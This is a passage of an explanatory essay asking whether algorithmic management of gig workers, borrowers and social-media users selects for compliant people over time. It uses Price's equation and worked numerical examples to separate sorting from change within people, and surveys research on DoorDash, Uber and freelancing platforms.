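# Does algorithmic management select for compliant people over time?

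## What it would mean for an algorithm to select for compliance

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of what managers do: assign, monitor and evaluate work, set pay, and sanction or dismiss workers. The term comes from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of ride-hailing based on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers, and on driver forums and company posts. There, the term covers "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the rules and devices around them. With this system, a few human managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

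Algorithmic management now reaches about a quarter of workers in the EU, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Eurofound's *AI, algorithmic management and the transformation of society, work, and employment* (2026), a concept paper from the EU's agency for research on work, covers public services and the flow of information as well as jobs. The term also loosely fits software that scores borrowers or polices what people post, since such software also tracks conduct, rewards some of it and shuts people out.

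Suppose that workers who go along with the software get more work and better terms, and stay longer. After some years the workforce may be more compliant than it was at the start, either because the software changed people or because the less compliant ones left. If the only change is that people left, nobody's character has altered, and those who left are presumably no more compliant than before. It would be more worrying if workers had learned to stop refusing.

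### Four kinds of system

Gig platforms hand out paid work one job at a time through an app. According to *Dasher Ratings Explained*, the American food-delivery company DoorDash tracks the share of offers each courier accepts, the share of accepted orders they complete, their lateness and their customer ratings. Couriers with good figures can get priority for well-paid orders. Those whose completion rate falls below 90%, or whose customer rating falls below 4.2 out of 5, risk deactivation, which closes their account and in effect dismisses them.

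Automated hiring systems score a résumé, a questionnaire, a game or a recorded interview. They advance high scorers to the next round and reject low scorers, often before anyone at the firm has looked at the application. Most applicants encounter a given employer's software only briefly, so it affects the workforce mainly by influencing who gets hired, though people who apply to many firms may learn what scores well.

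Credit scores rank borrowers by risk. The best-known American one, the FICO score, predicts how likely a person is to repay a debt as agreed, and 90% of the top US lenders use it, according to FICO (2026). Payment history counts for about 35% of the score, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and the mix of credit types and new credit for 10% each. A high score helps a borrower get approval, lower interest and a higher limit, while a low one can lead to more expensive loans or none. People can also drop out by not borrowing, because FICO only scores people who have an account at least six months old and one that a lender has reported in the past six months.

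Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses moderation software to predict whether a post breaks its rules. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software could remove a post when its prediction was near-certain and otherwise passed the post to human reviewers. Users get little for following the rules except continued use of their accounts, and they get strikes for breaking them. Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives the usual scale for Facebook: a warning for the first strike, a one-day ban on posting for the seventh, a 30-day ban for the tenth, and eventually a disabled account. Meta plans to give AI more of this enforcement over the next few years, though people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026).

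### Compliance, pliability and keeping one's word

Compliance means doing what the system requires, whatever the person thinks of it. Pliability is narrower, meaning a readiness to comply even against one's own interest or judgement. Both differ from skill, which is the ability to do the job well, and from reliability, which is the habit of doing what one has agreed to do. A courier who turns down nine offers in ten but delivers the tenth hot and on time is reliable but hardly compliant. Someone who accepts every offer at any price may still be unreliable, for example by abandoning a third of the orders.

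DoorDash's two main rates reflect this distinction. The completion rate measures how reliably couriers complete the orders they accept, and it must be at least 90%. The acceptance rate measures how willing they are to take the orders they are offered, and it has no minimum. But under the *Overall Dasher Rating*, the scheme DoorDash uses in most of the United States, acceptance is one of six factors that earn couriers points. Points set a courier's status, which determines their priority on offers, including the best-paid ones. Some couriers with higher status can also use an option called Store Pause to block offers from a chosen store for two weeks, so accepting offers helps couriers earn a limited freedom to refuse them.

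How much this pressures a courier depends on the weights. DoorDash's *Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* describes an earlier pilot that gave up to 35 points for completion, 30 for punctuality, 25 for acceptance and 10 for customer ratings. The top status began at 75 points. A courier with full marks on the other three factors could reach it with no acceptance points, but a courier who lost points on those factors had to make them up through acceptance.

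Platforms can also penalize refusals with worse terms instead of dismissal. In 2015 Lee and colleagues reported that Uber and Lyft drivers with low ratings and acceptance rates risked review or even immediate deactivation. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023) lists acceptance and cancellation rates among the things that do not lead to drivers losing their accounts. This weakens selection through dismissal without ending it. Even without being dismissed, drivers who refuse a lot may get poorer work, earn less and quit.

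A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a driver is pliable either. At the time of the 2015 study, drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request, and every refusal lowered the rate equally. Women who declined men without a profile picture at night, out of concern for their safety, lost as much as drivers who just didn't feel like driving. One Lyft driver had worked out that the pickup radius grew the longer a driver waited, and so switched the app off and on at traffic lights to keep distant requests from arriving. Others parked among rival cars to avoid requests altogether while they collected an hourly guarantee. These drivers kept their acceptance rates high by using their judgement rather than giving it up. Another driver did comply with assignments, taking pickups as far as 17 miles away, but only because there were few drivers nearby and the assignments made sense.

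The same distinctions apply in the other settings, though less clearly. Credit scores mostly reward reliability, since the largest component is whether people pay on time. But FICO leaves income and savings out of the score, advises people not to close unused cards to raise their score, and treats someone with no cards as a higher risk than someone who has managed cards responsibly. A household that dislikes debt and pays cash may be as trustworthy as any other and have no score. In hiring, a pliable applicant would accept any terms, but an interview may select someone who only sounds willing to. In moderation, compliance means following the rules, while pliability would mean staying silent about things the rules allow.

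### Three ways a group can become more compliant

Sorting is a change in a group's average behaviour that happens because different people enter, stay or leave, even if no individual changes. Dismissal is the most obvious cause, but resignation and recruitment can also have this effect. Uber and Lyft sometimes promoted long-standing drivers with high ratings and acceptance rates to be mentors and recruiters, who brought in new drivers and oversaw their applications. This gave drivers who had benefited from accepting rides a say in who joined.

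Adaptation is a change in how the same people behave while the system's rewards and penalties are in force. One driver in the study kept a candy tray and offered passengers a choice of music to get five-star ratings. Another used to worry about every dip in the score, but stopped after realizing how much error it contained. Adaptation can therefore weaken with experience as well as strengthen.

Lasting change is change in the same people that remains after the rewards and penalties are gone, or that shows in other settings. This is the strongest claim and the hardest to establish. Lee and colleagues suggest one way it could happen. Research on motivation suggests that outside rewards can weaken a person's own reasons for doing something, so a naturally friendly driver might end up being friendly for the star ratings. They raise this only as a possibility, and their interviews could not have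 settled it because the drivers had been on the platforms for 149 days on average, and all of them talked about a system that was still running or that they had recently known.

### Separating who stays from who changes

A piece of algebra from evolutionary biology keeps sorting apart from change within people. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published it in 1970. In the notation closest to Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads:

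Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

- i labels one person in the group at the start.
- zᵢ is that person's starting value on the trait of interest, here the acceptance rate.
- Δzᵢ is the change in that person's own value by the end of the period.
- wᵢ is the person's relative fitness, which here means the chance of still being in the group at the end, divided by the average chance for everyone. By construction the average of w is 1.
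- E is the average over everyone who was in the group at the start.
- Cov is the covariance, E(wz) − E(w)E(z). It is positive when people with high z also tend to have high w.
- Δz̄ is the change in the group's average.

Biologists usually measure fitness by counting offspring, but *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* also counts an individual's own survival over the interval as part of its fitness. Staying in the job is therefore a reasonable stand-in for fitness in a group where nobody reproduces.

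Each person who started counts towards the final average in proportion to w and by then has the value z + Δz, so the final average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the starting average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z, which measures sorting. The remaining term, E(wΔz), is change within people, weighted towards those who stay. *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a study of body mass in wild birds, splits the change in an average the same way, into changes in the mix of classes and changes in the value within each class.

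Some critics think the equation is empty. Gardner reports that they compare it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner grants that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but defends it as a general definition of selection. The equation cannot show that an algorithm selects for compliance, but it specifies what anyone must measure before making that claim. Selection also need not be the larger term. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) argues that features of culture that look like products of selection may owe more to transmission, the equation's second term.

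A hypothetical platform has 1,000 workers. Half are eager and accept 90% of offers, and half are choosy and accept 60%, so the average acceptance rate is 75%. Each month, 5% of the remaining eager workers and 10% of the remaining choosy ones leave. After 12 months, 54.0% of the eager workers (0.95^12) and 28.2% of the choosy ones (0.90^12) are left, or about 270 and 141 people. The average acceptance rate has risen to 79.7%, although no individual worker's rate has changed.

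The equation gives the same answer. Across the whole group, the chance of staying is 41.1%, so w is about 1.313 for an eager worker and 0.687 for a choosy one. Eager workers start 15 points above the average and choosy workers 15 points below, so the covariance is ½ × 0.313 × 15 + ½ × (−0.313) × (−15), or 4.7 points. If everyone's acceptance rate also rises by 5 points, the second term is 5 and the average at the end is 84.7%, with 4.7 points of the increase coming from sorting and 5 from change within people.

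If only the choosy workers become more compliant, by 10 points, the second term is 3.4 rather than 5. This is because more of them have left than of the other workers, and people who quit don't count toward the final average.

Sorting also has a limit. Gardner shows that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait, so without variation there is nothing to sort, however harsh the system. In the example, sorting alone would raise the average to 83.6% after two years and 86.3% after three, when only about 90 of the 1,000 would be left, and the average could never pass 90%. Unlike adaptation and lasting change, sorting cannot produce anyone more compliant than the most compliant person there at the start.

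If the exit rates are swapped, so that eager workers leave at 10% a month and choosy workers at 5%, sorting alone lowers the average acceptance rate from 75% to 70.3%. This could happen if people who take every offer wear themselves out on bad trips, while choosy workers do well enough to stay. The direction of selection depends on which workers the system drives away, and a rule that formally rewards acceptance does not necessarily drive away those who refuse.

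Even a clear positive covariance between compliance and how long workers stay would not show that the software caused it. People who badly need the money may both accept more offers and stay longer, under a human dispatcher as much as under an app. To attribute the sorting to the software, researchers need a comparison group without it or a change in its rules.

### What happens when the system goes off

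The equation's second term combines adaptation and lasting change, which would separate if the platform dropped its scores, priorities and penalties overnight. Workers who had accepted more work only because of these incentives would return to their old habits, so adaptation would end at once, while lasting change would remain. The effect of sorting would also remain at first, because the choosy workers who left would not come back overnight, but it would fade as newcomers replaced the people who had stayed.

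In an invented but plausible example, eager and choosy workers both leave at a rate of 7.5% a month after the switch-off, and the platform replaces each leaver with a newcomer drawn from the original half-and-half mix. A year later, 39% of the workforce is still from before the switch-off.

| What had happened in the first year | Average just before switch-off | Just after | A year later, everyone | A year later, only those from before |
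|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | 79.7% | 79.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |
| Sorting plus 5 points of adaptation | 84.7% | 79.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |
| Sorting plus 5 points of lasting change | 84.7% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 84.7% |

The average for everyone drifts back towards 75% in every row, even where people changed permanently, because the newcomers never went through the system. A researcher who tracked only this average might conclude that nothing had lasted. Researchers need to follow the same people to find lasting change, and they need to know who left to find sorting.

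The following sections check the evidence against these predictions, though real systems are seldom switched off completely. Usually a change removes only some of the pressure, as when a platform stops deactivating people for low acceptance rates (Uber did so at some point between 2015 and 2023), a debt in collection drops off a credit report after seven years, or a driver moves to a rival app with different rules. Drivers who keep accepting jobs after a rule change may have become pliable, but they may also have learned which jobs are worth taking, or not have heard that the rule is gone.

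## Three views of what algorithmic management does to people

Researchers disagree about whether and how managing people by software makes them more compliant. Some think it does. Others, mostly economists, think it rewards skill and reliability and leaves most people better off. Sociologists of work often think such control is never complete, and so produces evasion and protest as well as obedience. These views overlap, and some works support more than one.

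### The case that it breeds pliability

The best-known image of this view, the invisible cage, comes from a study of a freelancing platform. Nearly every freelancer there had close to five stars, so the ratings did little to help clients choose. The platform therefore introduced a new rating algorithm and kept its criteria secret. *The Invisible Cage* (Hatim Rahman, 2021) draws on more than three years of interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user to examine how freelancers coped. When a project ended, some saw their scores rise and others saw them fall, although they could find nothing that had gone wrong. Even the most successful freelancers could not work out the criteria, and nobody could appeal, according to Rahman's summary for the blog Marxist Sociology, *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021).

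The name plays on the "iron cage", the sociologist Max Weber's image of a bureaucracy whose rigid rules trap people. In *Hatim Rahman's "Inside the Invisible Cage"* (2024), a short piece on the book that followed the study, Rahman calls the new cage invisible because organizations can quickly change the criteria for success for huge numbers of people, without notice, explanation or recourse. He calls it a cage because algorithms increasingly control people's opportunities without their say.

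Hidden criteria could push people to do more than a system requires. A DoorDash courier who knows that the minimum completion rate is 90% can drop the occasional order without fear. If DoorDash kept the rate secret, a cautious courier would complete nearly every order, and might also accept poor offers and put up with rude customers in case those things counted too. Since the courier could not tell which of these sacrifices mattered, they would have no obvious point at which to stop making them.

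Some freelancers behave in this way. Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2020), in *Pacifying the Algorithm*, analysed 12,294 comments from an online community of freelancers and found what they call anticipatory compliance. People undervalued their own work, kept a low profile, contacted fewer clients and restrained their emotions to satisfy mechanisms they partly had to guess at. Charging too little for fear of a rule that may not exist comes close to pliability, although giving up some money to protect an account can also be prudent.

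In the law professor Veena Dubal's account, companies steer workers in large part through pay. Her *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) defines the term as paying people different hourly rates for broadly similar work, with formulas that keep changing and draw on data about location, behaviour, demand and supply. The term covers how companies allocate jobs as well as how they price them, since a driver without a passenger earns nothing. It is modelled on price discrimination, in which a firm charges each customer as much as it thinks that customer will pay. Applied to wages, this would mean paying each worker as little as that worker will accept. Uber denies that it varies prices by profiling its users.

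Dubal contrasts this with Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of timing factory workers' movements and standardizing their jobs. The engineer Frederick Taylor defended it as fair because it replaced guesswork with rules that both sides could know and that workers could cite in complaints. Dubal thinks Taylor misjudged how much power employers had, but accepts that people need to know the rules they work under. In Dubal's account, firms like Uber and Amazon use data to reward the behaviour they want and punish other behaviour by withholding work. Drivers choose whether to head for a busy district or chase a bonus, which feels like freedom, but the firm sets the terms and can change them once drivers have worked them out. Dubal calls this an illusion of agency, and the drivers who depend most on the income often compare the work to gambling.

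If this is right, workers who refuse an offer may lose future jobs, but accepting is risky too. Someone who takes a low offer has shown they will work for that amount, so the next offer may be lower. This is the ratchet effect, in which performing willingly tends to bring worse terms later. Workers caught in it could become steadily more compliant and worse paid.

Control may also work through how people see themselves. Cameron, Conzon and Lam, in *Selling the self* (2025), ask why people keep returning to platform work that many of them describe as precarious and tightly controlled. They point to "neo-normative control", which uses people's wish for independence and self-expression to direct them towards the organization's goals. Platforms encourage workers to treat themselves as the product for sale, to bring their whole selves to the job, and to enjoy its game-like features. A driver who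 feels like the owner of a small business may respond to a bad week by driving more, where an employee might have complained to a boss. Drivers may also learn skills that are useful on only one platform, such as how to take advantage of Uber's surge pricing, which makes it harder to move to other work.

The law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger extend the argument well beyond work. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), they worry that designed environments train people to act like simple machines, giving a predictable response to each stimulus. One of their main examples is the online contract. The terms are too long to read and impossible to negotiate, so the user clicks to agree. Each click is reasonable, but after thousands of them people may click without deliberating at all, and they may develop a lasting habit that carries over to situations where deliberation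 matters.

Rahman's book describes a platform, called TalentFinder, whose terms of service gave the company the right to remove any feedback it judged to be against its business interests. None of the people Rahman interviewed indicated that they had read the agreements, let alone objected to them.

In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy focus more on what scores mean to the people who have them. Organizations now rank people continually from records of what they have done. Because a score comes from someone's own conduct, a high one seems to show merit and a low one a personal failing. People who accept that judgement hold themselves to the system's standard without being forced. They will try to improve their position, for instance by borrowing and repaying in the approved way, and are less likely to ask who chose the criteria or why so much should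 depend on one number.

Rahman's own findings fit poorly with the claim that hidden criteria make people obedient. The freelancers could not align their behaviour with criteria they could not identify. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others cut back their activity on the platform. Those who depended on the platform and had seen their scores fall tried to persuade clients to pay them outside it, though this could get their accounts suspended. Those who did not depend on it looked for gig work elsewhere, with little success because no other platform offered the same access to clients. Rahman points out that both reactions hurt the platform. Hidden criteria can therefore make people frustrated and insecure without making them do what the platform wants.

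How much a worker depends on a platform may matter more than how its software is designed. Drawing on a five-year research project on food delivery and domestic cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York, Niels van Doorn (2024) argues in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* that platforms have most power over people who rely on them for a living. A courier may accept every order, for example, because they need the money for rent. That reliance changes as other jobs, family support or debts come and go, and the same app can protect people from some risks while exposing them to others.

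Cameron and colleagues report that the typical driver stays on a ride-hailing platform for less than six months, which leaves little time for deep habits to form. The best reply to this objection is *The Experimental Hand* (Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran, 2023), which followed one of the world's largest digital labour platforms as it moved from open experiments on its workers to concealed and then unlimited ones. Workers gained autonomy, then lost it, and eventually treated the loss as "business as usual". This doesn't show that they became pliable, since people can resent a lack of autonomy even when they regard it as normal. But people who no longer expect a say are probably less likely to demand one.

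The wider claims need evidence that the habits and self-judgements people form under algorithmic management carry over to the rest of their lives, which they may not always do. For example, someone who clicks through terms that nobody can negotiate loses little by not reading them, and may still read every line when buying a house. The idea that people take scores as a measure of their worth is also hard to reconcile with the driver in Lee and colleagues' study who stopped worrying about star ratings.

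### The case that it rewards good work

Economists tend to start from the problem that an employer cannot easily see how much each worker produces. Suppose a firm pays all its couriers $20 an hour, and a fast courier makes three deliveries an hour while a slow one makes two. If the firm can count deliveries cheaply, it can pay $8 for each one instead, so that the fast courier earns $24 an hour and the slow one $16. Fast couriers from other firms now have a reason to join, and slow ones have a reason to leave or speed up. The workforce becomes more productive mainly because of who joins and who leaves, and nobody has to become more compliant.

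Software has made this kind of measurement possible in many more jobs. Even critics of algorithmic management accept that it brings gains of this sort. In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) review research across several disciplines. They summarize a large literature in which algorithms help firms make more accurate decisions, coordinate small tasks automatically and learn faster from what users do, but they object that this literature leaves out the struggle over control.

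Measurement might also be fairer than a supervisor with favourites. In a study that Dubal discusses, Uber's chief economist, Jonathan Hall, and four co-authors wrote that neither the company's pay formula nor its system for assigning riders takes account of a driver's gender. Women still earned about 7% less than men. The economists attributed the gap to men's techniques, greater experience with Uber and faster driving, so on their account pay depended on what drivers did. Dubal replies that the firm chose a pay structure in which those differences matter so much. Both could be right, because a pay formula can ignore gender and still reflect the firm's choice about what to reward.

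The value of choosing one's hours is the most developed part of the economists' case. M. Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier, Peter Rossi and Emily Oehlsen set it out in *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), a study of Uber drivers. They begin with the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which a person will do a given job, and observe that it changes from hour to hour. An hour when a child is ill costs a parent far more than a quiet Tuesday afternoon. A driver gains from each hour worked by the amount that pay exceeds the reservation wage for that hour:

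Gain = the sum of (w − rₕ) over the hours worked

- w is the hourly pay.
- rₕ is the reservation wage in hour h.

Drivers who can choose their hours will work only when the pay is more than the least they would accept for that hour, so they gain from every hour they work. Suppose pay is $20 an hour and a driver has 20 possible hours a week. The driver would work ten of those hours for $10 each, but would need $30 each for the other ten because something more pressing comes up. Nobody can say in advance which hours will be which. A driver who decides on the day works the ten easy hours and gains $10 on each, or $100 in total. A fixed ten-hour shift would on average include five hours of each kind, gaining $50 and losing $50, so the driver would be no better off than without the job. Chen and colleagues estimated that real drivers gained more than twice as much from flexible work as they would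 from less flexible arrangements.

On this view, the people who stay on a platform may be those whose lives suit it. Their long service would then reflect a good match between worker and job, even if outsiders see it as submission.

Lending works in a similar way. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers default 2% of the time and the other half 18% of the time, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. A lender who cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone about 11.1% interest to break even, before other costs. With an accurate score, it can charge the reliable group about 2.0% and the rest about 22.0%. The reliable borrowers no longer pay for other people's defaults, and they can prove themselves to a lender who has never met them. Most people think keeping a promise to repay deserves some reward.

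Content moderation offers perhaps the clearest case for selecting compliant people. Abusive users can drive others away or frighten them into silence, so a platform that removes them may leave everyone else freer to speak. People who hold the performance view can accept that software selects for compliance here, and argue that a reasonable rule deserves compliance and that people lose little by following it.

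The $100 gain in the flexibility argument depends on the firm paying $20 for hours that the driver would have worked for $10. If the firm learned the driver's reservation wage and offered $11, the gain would fall to $10 a week, even though the driver still chose every hour. Dubal's worry about personalized pay therefore applies directly to the economists' best argument. Choosing their own hours protects workers' earnings only while the firm does not know what pay they would accept, or cannot offer that little because a rival would pay more.

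Flexibility also doesn't have to come with this kind of management. Dubal cites research on Bring Your Package, a delivery platform that hired its contractors as employees when California tightened its rules on who counts as a contractor. Workers kept the scheduling flexibility they wanted, and the firm lost no efficiency. This is only one company, but it suggests that firms could offer the flexibility workers value without variable pay or hidden scores. Being free to choose when to log on is also different from being free to turn down jobs once logged on. DoorDash, for example, gives workers points for accepting jobs.

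Whether a high acceptance rate is good performance depends on the definition of performance. Anyone would count three deliveries an hour as good performance. The platform also counts accepting every order, because a refused order has to go to someone else and the customer waits longer. But a courier who accepts an order that is worth less than the petrol and time it takes is complying against their own interest. Software that scores this as good work uses the platform's definition of performance.

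The fairness argument also assumes that people can find out what the system rewards, as Taylor thought they should. The platform Rahman studied had an economically defensible reason to hide its criteria, because users had found the earlier ratings easy to game and the ratings no longer separated good freelancers from bad. But secret criteria leave honest people unable to improve, so neither open nor secret criteria reliably reward good work.

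### The case that people push back

Kellogg and colleagues take their central idea from the economist Richard Edwards, who in 1979 described the workplace as "contested terrain". Managers bring in new technology to get more value out of labour, and workers resist in order to keep their autonomy and dignity. Edwards divided control into three tasks: telling people what to do, checking how well they do it, and punishing or rewarding them. Kellogg and colleagues find that employers now use algorithms in two ways for each task:

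| Task of control | How employers use algorithms for it |
|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting and recommending |
| Evaluation | Recording and rating |
| Discipline | Replacing and rewarding |

DoorDash's scheme, with its recorded rates, customer ratings, priority and deactivation, uses at least four of the six.

Kellogg and colleagues argue that workers have found ways around every earlier form of control. Assembly lines fixed the pace of work, and workers sabotaged machines, collectively held back effort and made private spaces in bathrooms and corridors. Bureaucracies controlled office workers through rules, and those workers responded with humour, cynicism, work-arounds and superficial compliance. Kellogg and colleagues think algorithms are a real departure from earlier technology because they are more comprehensive, instantaneous, interactive and opaque, and can remove the human manager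 who might have made an exception. They still see the same struggle continuing in new forms, which they call algoactivism.

Individuals resist in several ways. Fashion buyers adjusted their employer's software recommendations to fit their own experience, and web journalists and legal professionals ignored the scores in their daily work. Some Airbnb hosts who disliked short stays figured out that they could be penalized for declining such guests directly, so they used filters to screen them out without penalty. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote scripts that alerted them when good tasks appeared. Freelancers checked how clients had rated others before accepting a contract, and some opened new accounts when bad ratings piled up.

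Employers also need people to run these systems, and those people have their own judgement. Kellogg and colleagues cite research on a police force that appointed intelligence officers to make patrols follow predictions of where crime would occur. These officers began to direct the patrols according to their own, largely subjective, interpretations of the predictions.

Workers can resist collectively too, by organizing, arguing in public about what is fair, and going to court. Dubal, whose account of pay supports the pliability view, also describes a self-organized British drivers' union that successfully sued Uber to have its members recognized as workers, and used data protection law to claim rights over the data and algorithms that set their pay.

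Steven Vallas and Juliet Schor, both sociologists, explain why gig platforms leave so much room for this. In their 2020 work, which van Doorn reviews at length, they call the platform a "permissive potentate". It keeps control of assigning tasks, setting prices and collecting data, but workers largely decide when and how to work, and customers do much of the evaluating. It can make money without much regard for what workers think. Vallas and Schor add that low barriers to entry give platforms a more varied workforce than other low-wage industries have. This variety means there are more differences between workers for sorting to act on, though a steady supply of newcomers also dilutes its effect. They concede that in ride-hailing and food delivery a platform can become a "permissive predator" that uses workers' freedom to its own advantage.

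Ferrari and Graham, of the Fairwork project on platform labour, also treat the power of algorithms as contested. Similarly, a researcher on a study of Uber drivers said in an interview with the University of Göttingen, *When the algorithm becomes the boss*, that algorithmic management is "not a one-way street".

Evidence of resistance does not show that a workforce is growing less compliant, however. Quitting is one way to resist, but it can raise the average acceptance rate of those who remain if the workers who leave accept less work. Workers who stay and game the system also look more compliant in the data than they are. Kellogg and colleagues themselves leave open whether opaque control produces "a climate of fear, passivity, and frustration".

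Some of the conduct that they classify as resistance looks a lot like giving in. In one online labour market, contractors who ran into problems offered to work for free in exchange for a good rating. These contractors got around the rating system, but they also did unpaid work because of it. Bucher and colleagues would probably count this as compliance, so two researchers could agree on the facts and still disagree about which view the case supports.

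Even successful rule-bending may serve the platform, because drivers who enjoy beating the app have to keep driving to do it. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, the study of Uber drivers discussed in the Göttingen interview, cites a 2024 study by Cameron in its review of earlier research. Some drivers in Cameron's study followed the app's nudges, and others manipulated the data they fed it. Both groups felt a sense of skill and agency that kept them aligned with the platform's goals.

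Platforms also learn from workers who get around their controls. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, carried out 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. One manager called the relationship "cat and mouse". When couriers faked their GPS location, platforms issued new versions of the app, and when couriers rented or swapped accounts, platforms introduced facial recognition. At one company, about 2% of orders had been marked as delivered when the customer had received nothing. The company cut that share by about 90% by having customers give couriers a two-digit code. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers who exploit gaps unwittingly contribute to their own control, because platforms then close those gaps.

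The managers may have overstated their success, since stopping this behaviour was part of some of their jobs. Keeping a customer's dinner and marking it delivered is closer to theft than to a defence of autonomy, so preventing it takes away no legitimate freedom. Managers also admitted that their companies had tolerated a good deal of cheating while trying to grow. But the study gives reason to doubt that workers can outwit the platforms indefinitely, because each trick works only until the platform notices it.

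Strikes are harder to deal with by changing the software. One manager said that no automated system could fix a collective decision to stop work, and another described talks with couriers about their demands. The platforms could still limit the damage, for example by automatically reducing the number of restaurants customers could order from when couriers were scarce. One manager estimated that a strike before Valentine's Day had cost the company "peanuts", but accepted that strikes could harm its reputation with investors.

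Strikes may also be uncommon. *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, attributes the low level of collective dissent in gig work partly to algorithmic management. Workers also differ in their motives and resources for resisting, and *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* criticizes earlier research for assuming that they can all use the same tactics. Research that Dasgupta and colleagues review suggests that some frustrated workers do nothing because they depend on the income and fear sanctions. The people under most pressure to comply may have the fewest ways to avoid complying.

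### Where the views part

Couriers who fit each view are easy to find. The views differ in what they predict about whole groups of people over time, and they imply different answers to five questions.

| Question | Pliability view | Performance view | Resistance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does compliance pay? | Perhaps at first, but willing people may get worse terms later | Yes, where it is part of doing the job well | Sometimes, and appearing to comply may pay as well |
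| Does time in the system make people more compliant? | Yes, as they stop expecting a say | Not in itself; they get better at the job, and those it doesn't suit leave | Not necessarily; they also learn ways around the rules |
| Do screens detect a trait or a performance? | Either, and repeated performance may become a trait | A trait, if the screen is a good one | Often a performance |
| Do changes last? | Yes, and they may spread to other settings | Good habits may last, but the case does not depend on it | Mostly not, once the pressure is off |
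| Can people refuse? | In principle, but at a cost that deters many | Yes, by logging off or going elsewhere | Yes, though some much more easily than others |

Whether compliance pays is the easiest question to test, at least in gig work, because platforms record both acceptance and earnings. If workers who accept nearly every job earn more per hour than similar workers who choose carefully, that supports the performance view. If they earn less and keep accepting, pliability becomes a more likely explanation, though they may also lack information or alternatives.

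The effects of time in the system are harder to study. If drivers accept more trips over time, the cause could be sorting or change within people. A fall in acceptance would also be open to interpretation. An economist would expect experienced drivers to refuse more trips as they learn which ones are worth taking, while a sociologist might call those refusals resistance.

A high score on a screening tool, such as a hiring test or credit check, may show what someone is like or only that they know what the tool rewards. Comparing these tools with human judgement is particularly important because human supervisors have also long rewarded rule-following. A test that favours compliant applicants might only reproduce what managers already preferred.

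Frischmann and Selinger, and Fourcade and Healy, make arguments about what people become, so it would count heavily against those arguments if people went back to their old behaviour as soon as the rewards and penalties stopped. An economist could accept either a lasting change or a return to old behaviour. Direct evidence is likely to be scarcest on this question, because no one follows most workers to their next job after they leave a platform.

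It is difficult to judge from behaviour alone whether people can refuse. Someone who never turns down a job may be content with the terms, unable to bear the consequences of refusing, or so used to accepting that they no longer consider refusing. Acceptance records look the same in all three cases, and the differences appear only when refusing becomes easier, through a change of rules, a better outside offer or a successful appeal.

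## Do gig platforms reward workers who accept everything, or pay them less?

A gig worker's hourly pay is the number of jobs they do in an hour multiplied by the average pay per job. Platforms influence both, since they choose which workers get each offer and, on most ride-hailing and delivery apps, also set the pay. A worker can get more jobs but earn less for each one. For example, a driver who accepts everything might make 2.2 trips an hour at $9 each, while a choosy driver makes 1.8 trips at $11. Both earn $19.80 an hour, but the first driver has made 22% more trips and used more petrol for the same money. Counting only trips would lead to the conclusion that the platform rewards compliance, and looking only at pay per trip would lead to the opposite one.

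At least one large platform gave more work to drivers who worked the hours it wanted. It is less clear whether platforms pay the most willing workers less for each job, because the two most relevant studies, one from Britain and one from the United States, had different results.

### Who gets the jobs

The best study of job allocation, *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024), uses records of every ride-hailing trip completed in December 2018 in an Asian city of about 11 million people. It focuses on one company, referred to as Platform X, which had more than 90% of the city's market. The main data cover 40,104 drivers and about 4.2 million hours of weekday work.

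Platform X typically sent each request to drivers within three kilometres and gave priority to those with higher scores. Drivers earned points for the hours they spent carrying passengers, with more points per hour at certain times, mainly midday and night. The score was the sum of a driver's points over the previous 30 days. A driver who normally worked every day and then took a week off would lose nearly a quarter of their score, and the missing week would count against them for another month. The app showed drivers the formula, their current score and the share of the city's drivers they outscored, and told them that a higher score brought higher priority.

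Every driver on Platform X worked under the same fare schedule and kept about 79% of the fare. The company therefore influenced drivers only through job allocation, which makes that effect easier to see.

Chen and colleagues divided the drivers into two groups by schedule, not by how well they drove. They labelled drivers "high-performing" if they worked at least two hours in a row at midday or at night on at least 8 of the month's 21 workdays. About 59% of drivers qualified. High-performing drivers worked an average of 159 hours in the month, compared with 26 for the rest.

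High-performing drivers earned about 8% more per hour. They received 7.1% more orders an hour, spent 10.5% less time waiting, and had slightly fewer passengers cancel on them. Chen and colleagues then checked whether these drivers were simply better at the job:

- They might know where the passengers are. But the gap hardly changed when the researchers compared drivers in the same square kilometre during the same 15 minutes.
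- They might drop bad trips. In fact they cancelled 18% less often than other drivers.
- They might drive faster. They did, but only by 0.5%, which would explain about a sixteenth of the gap.

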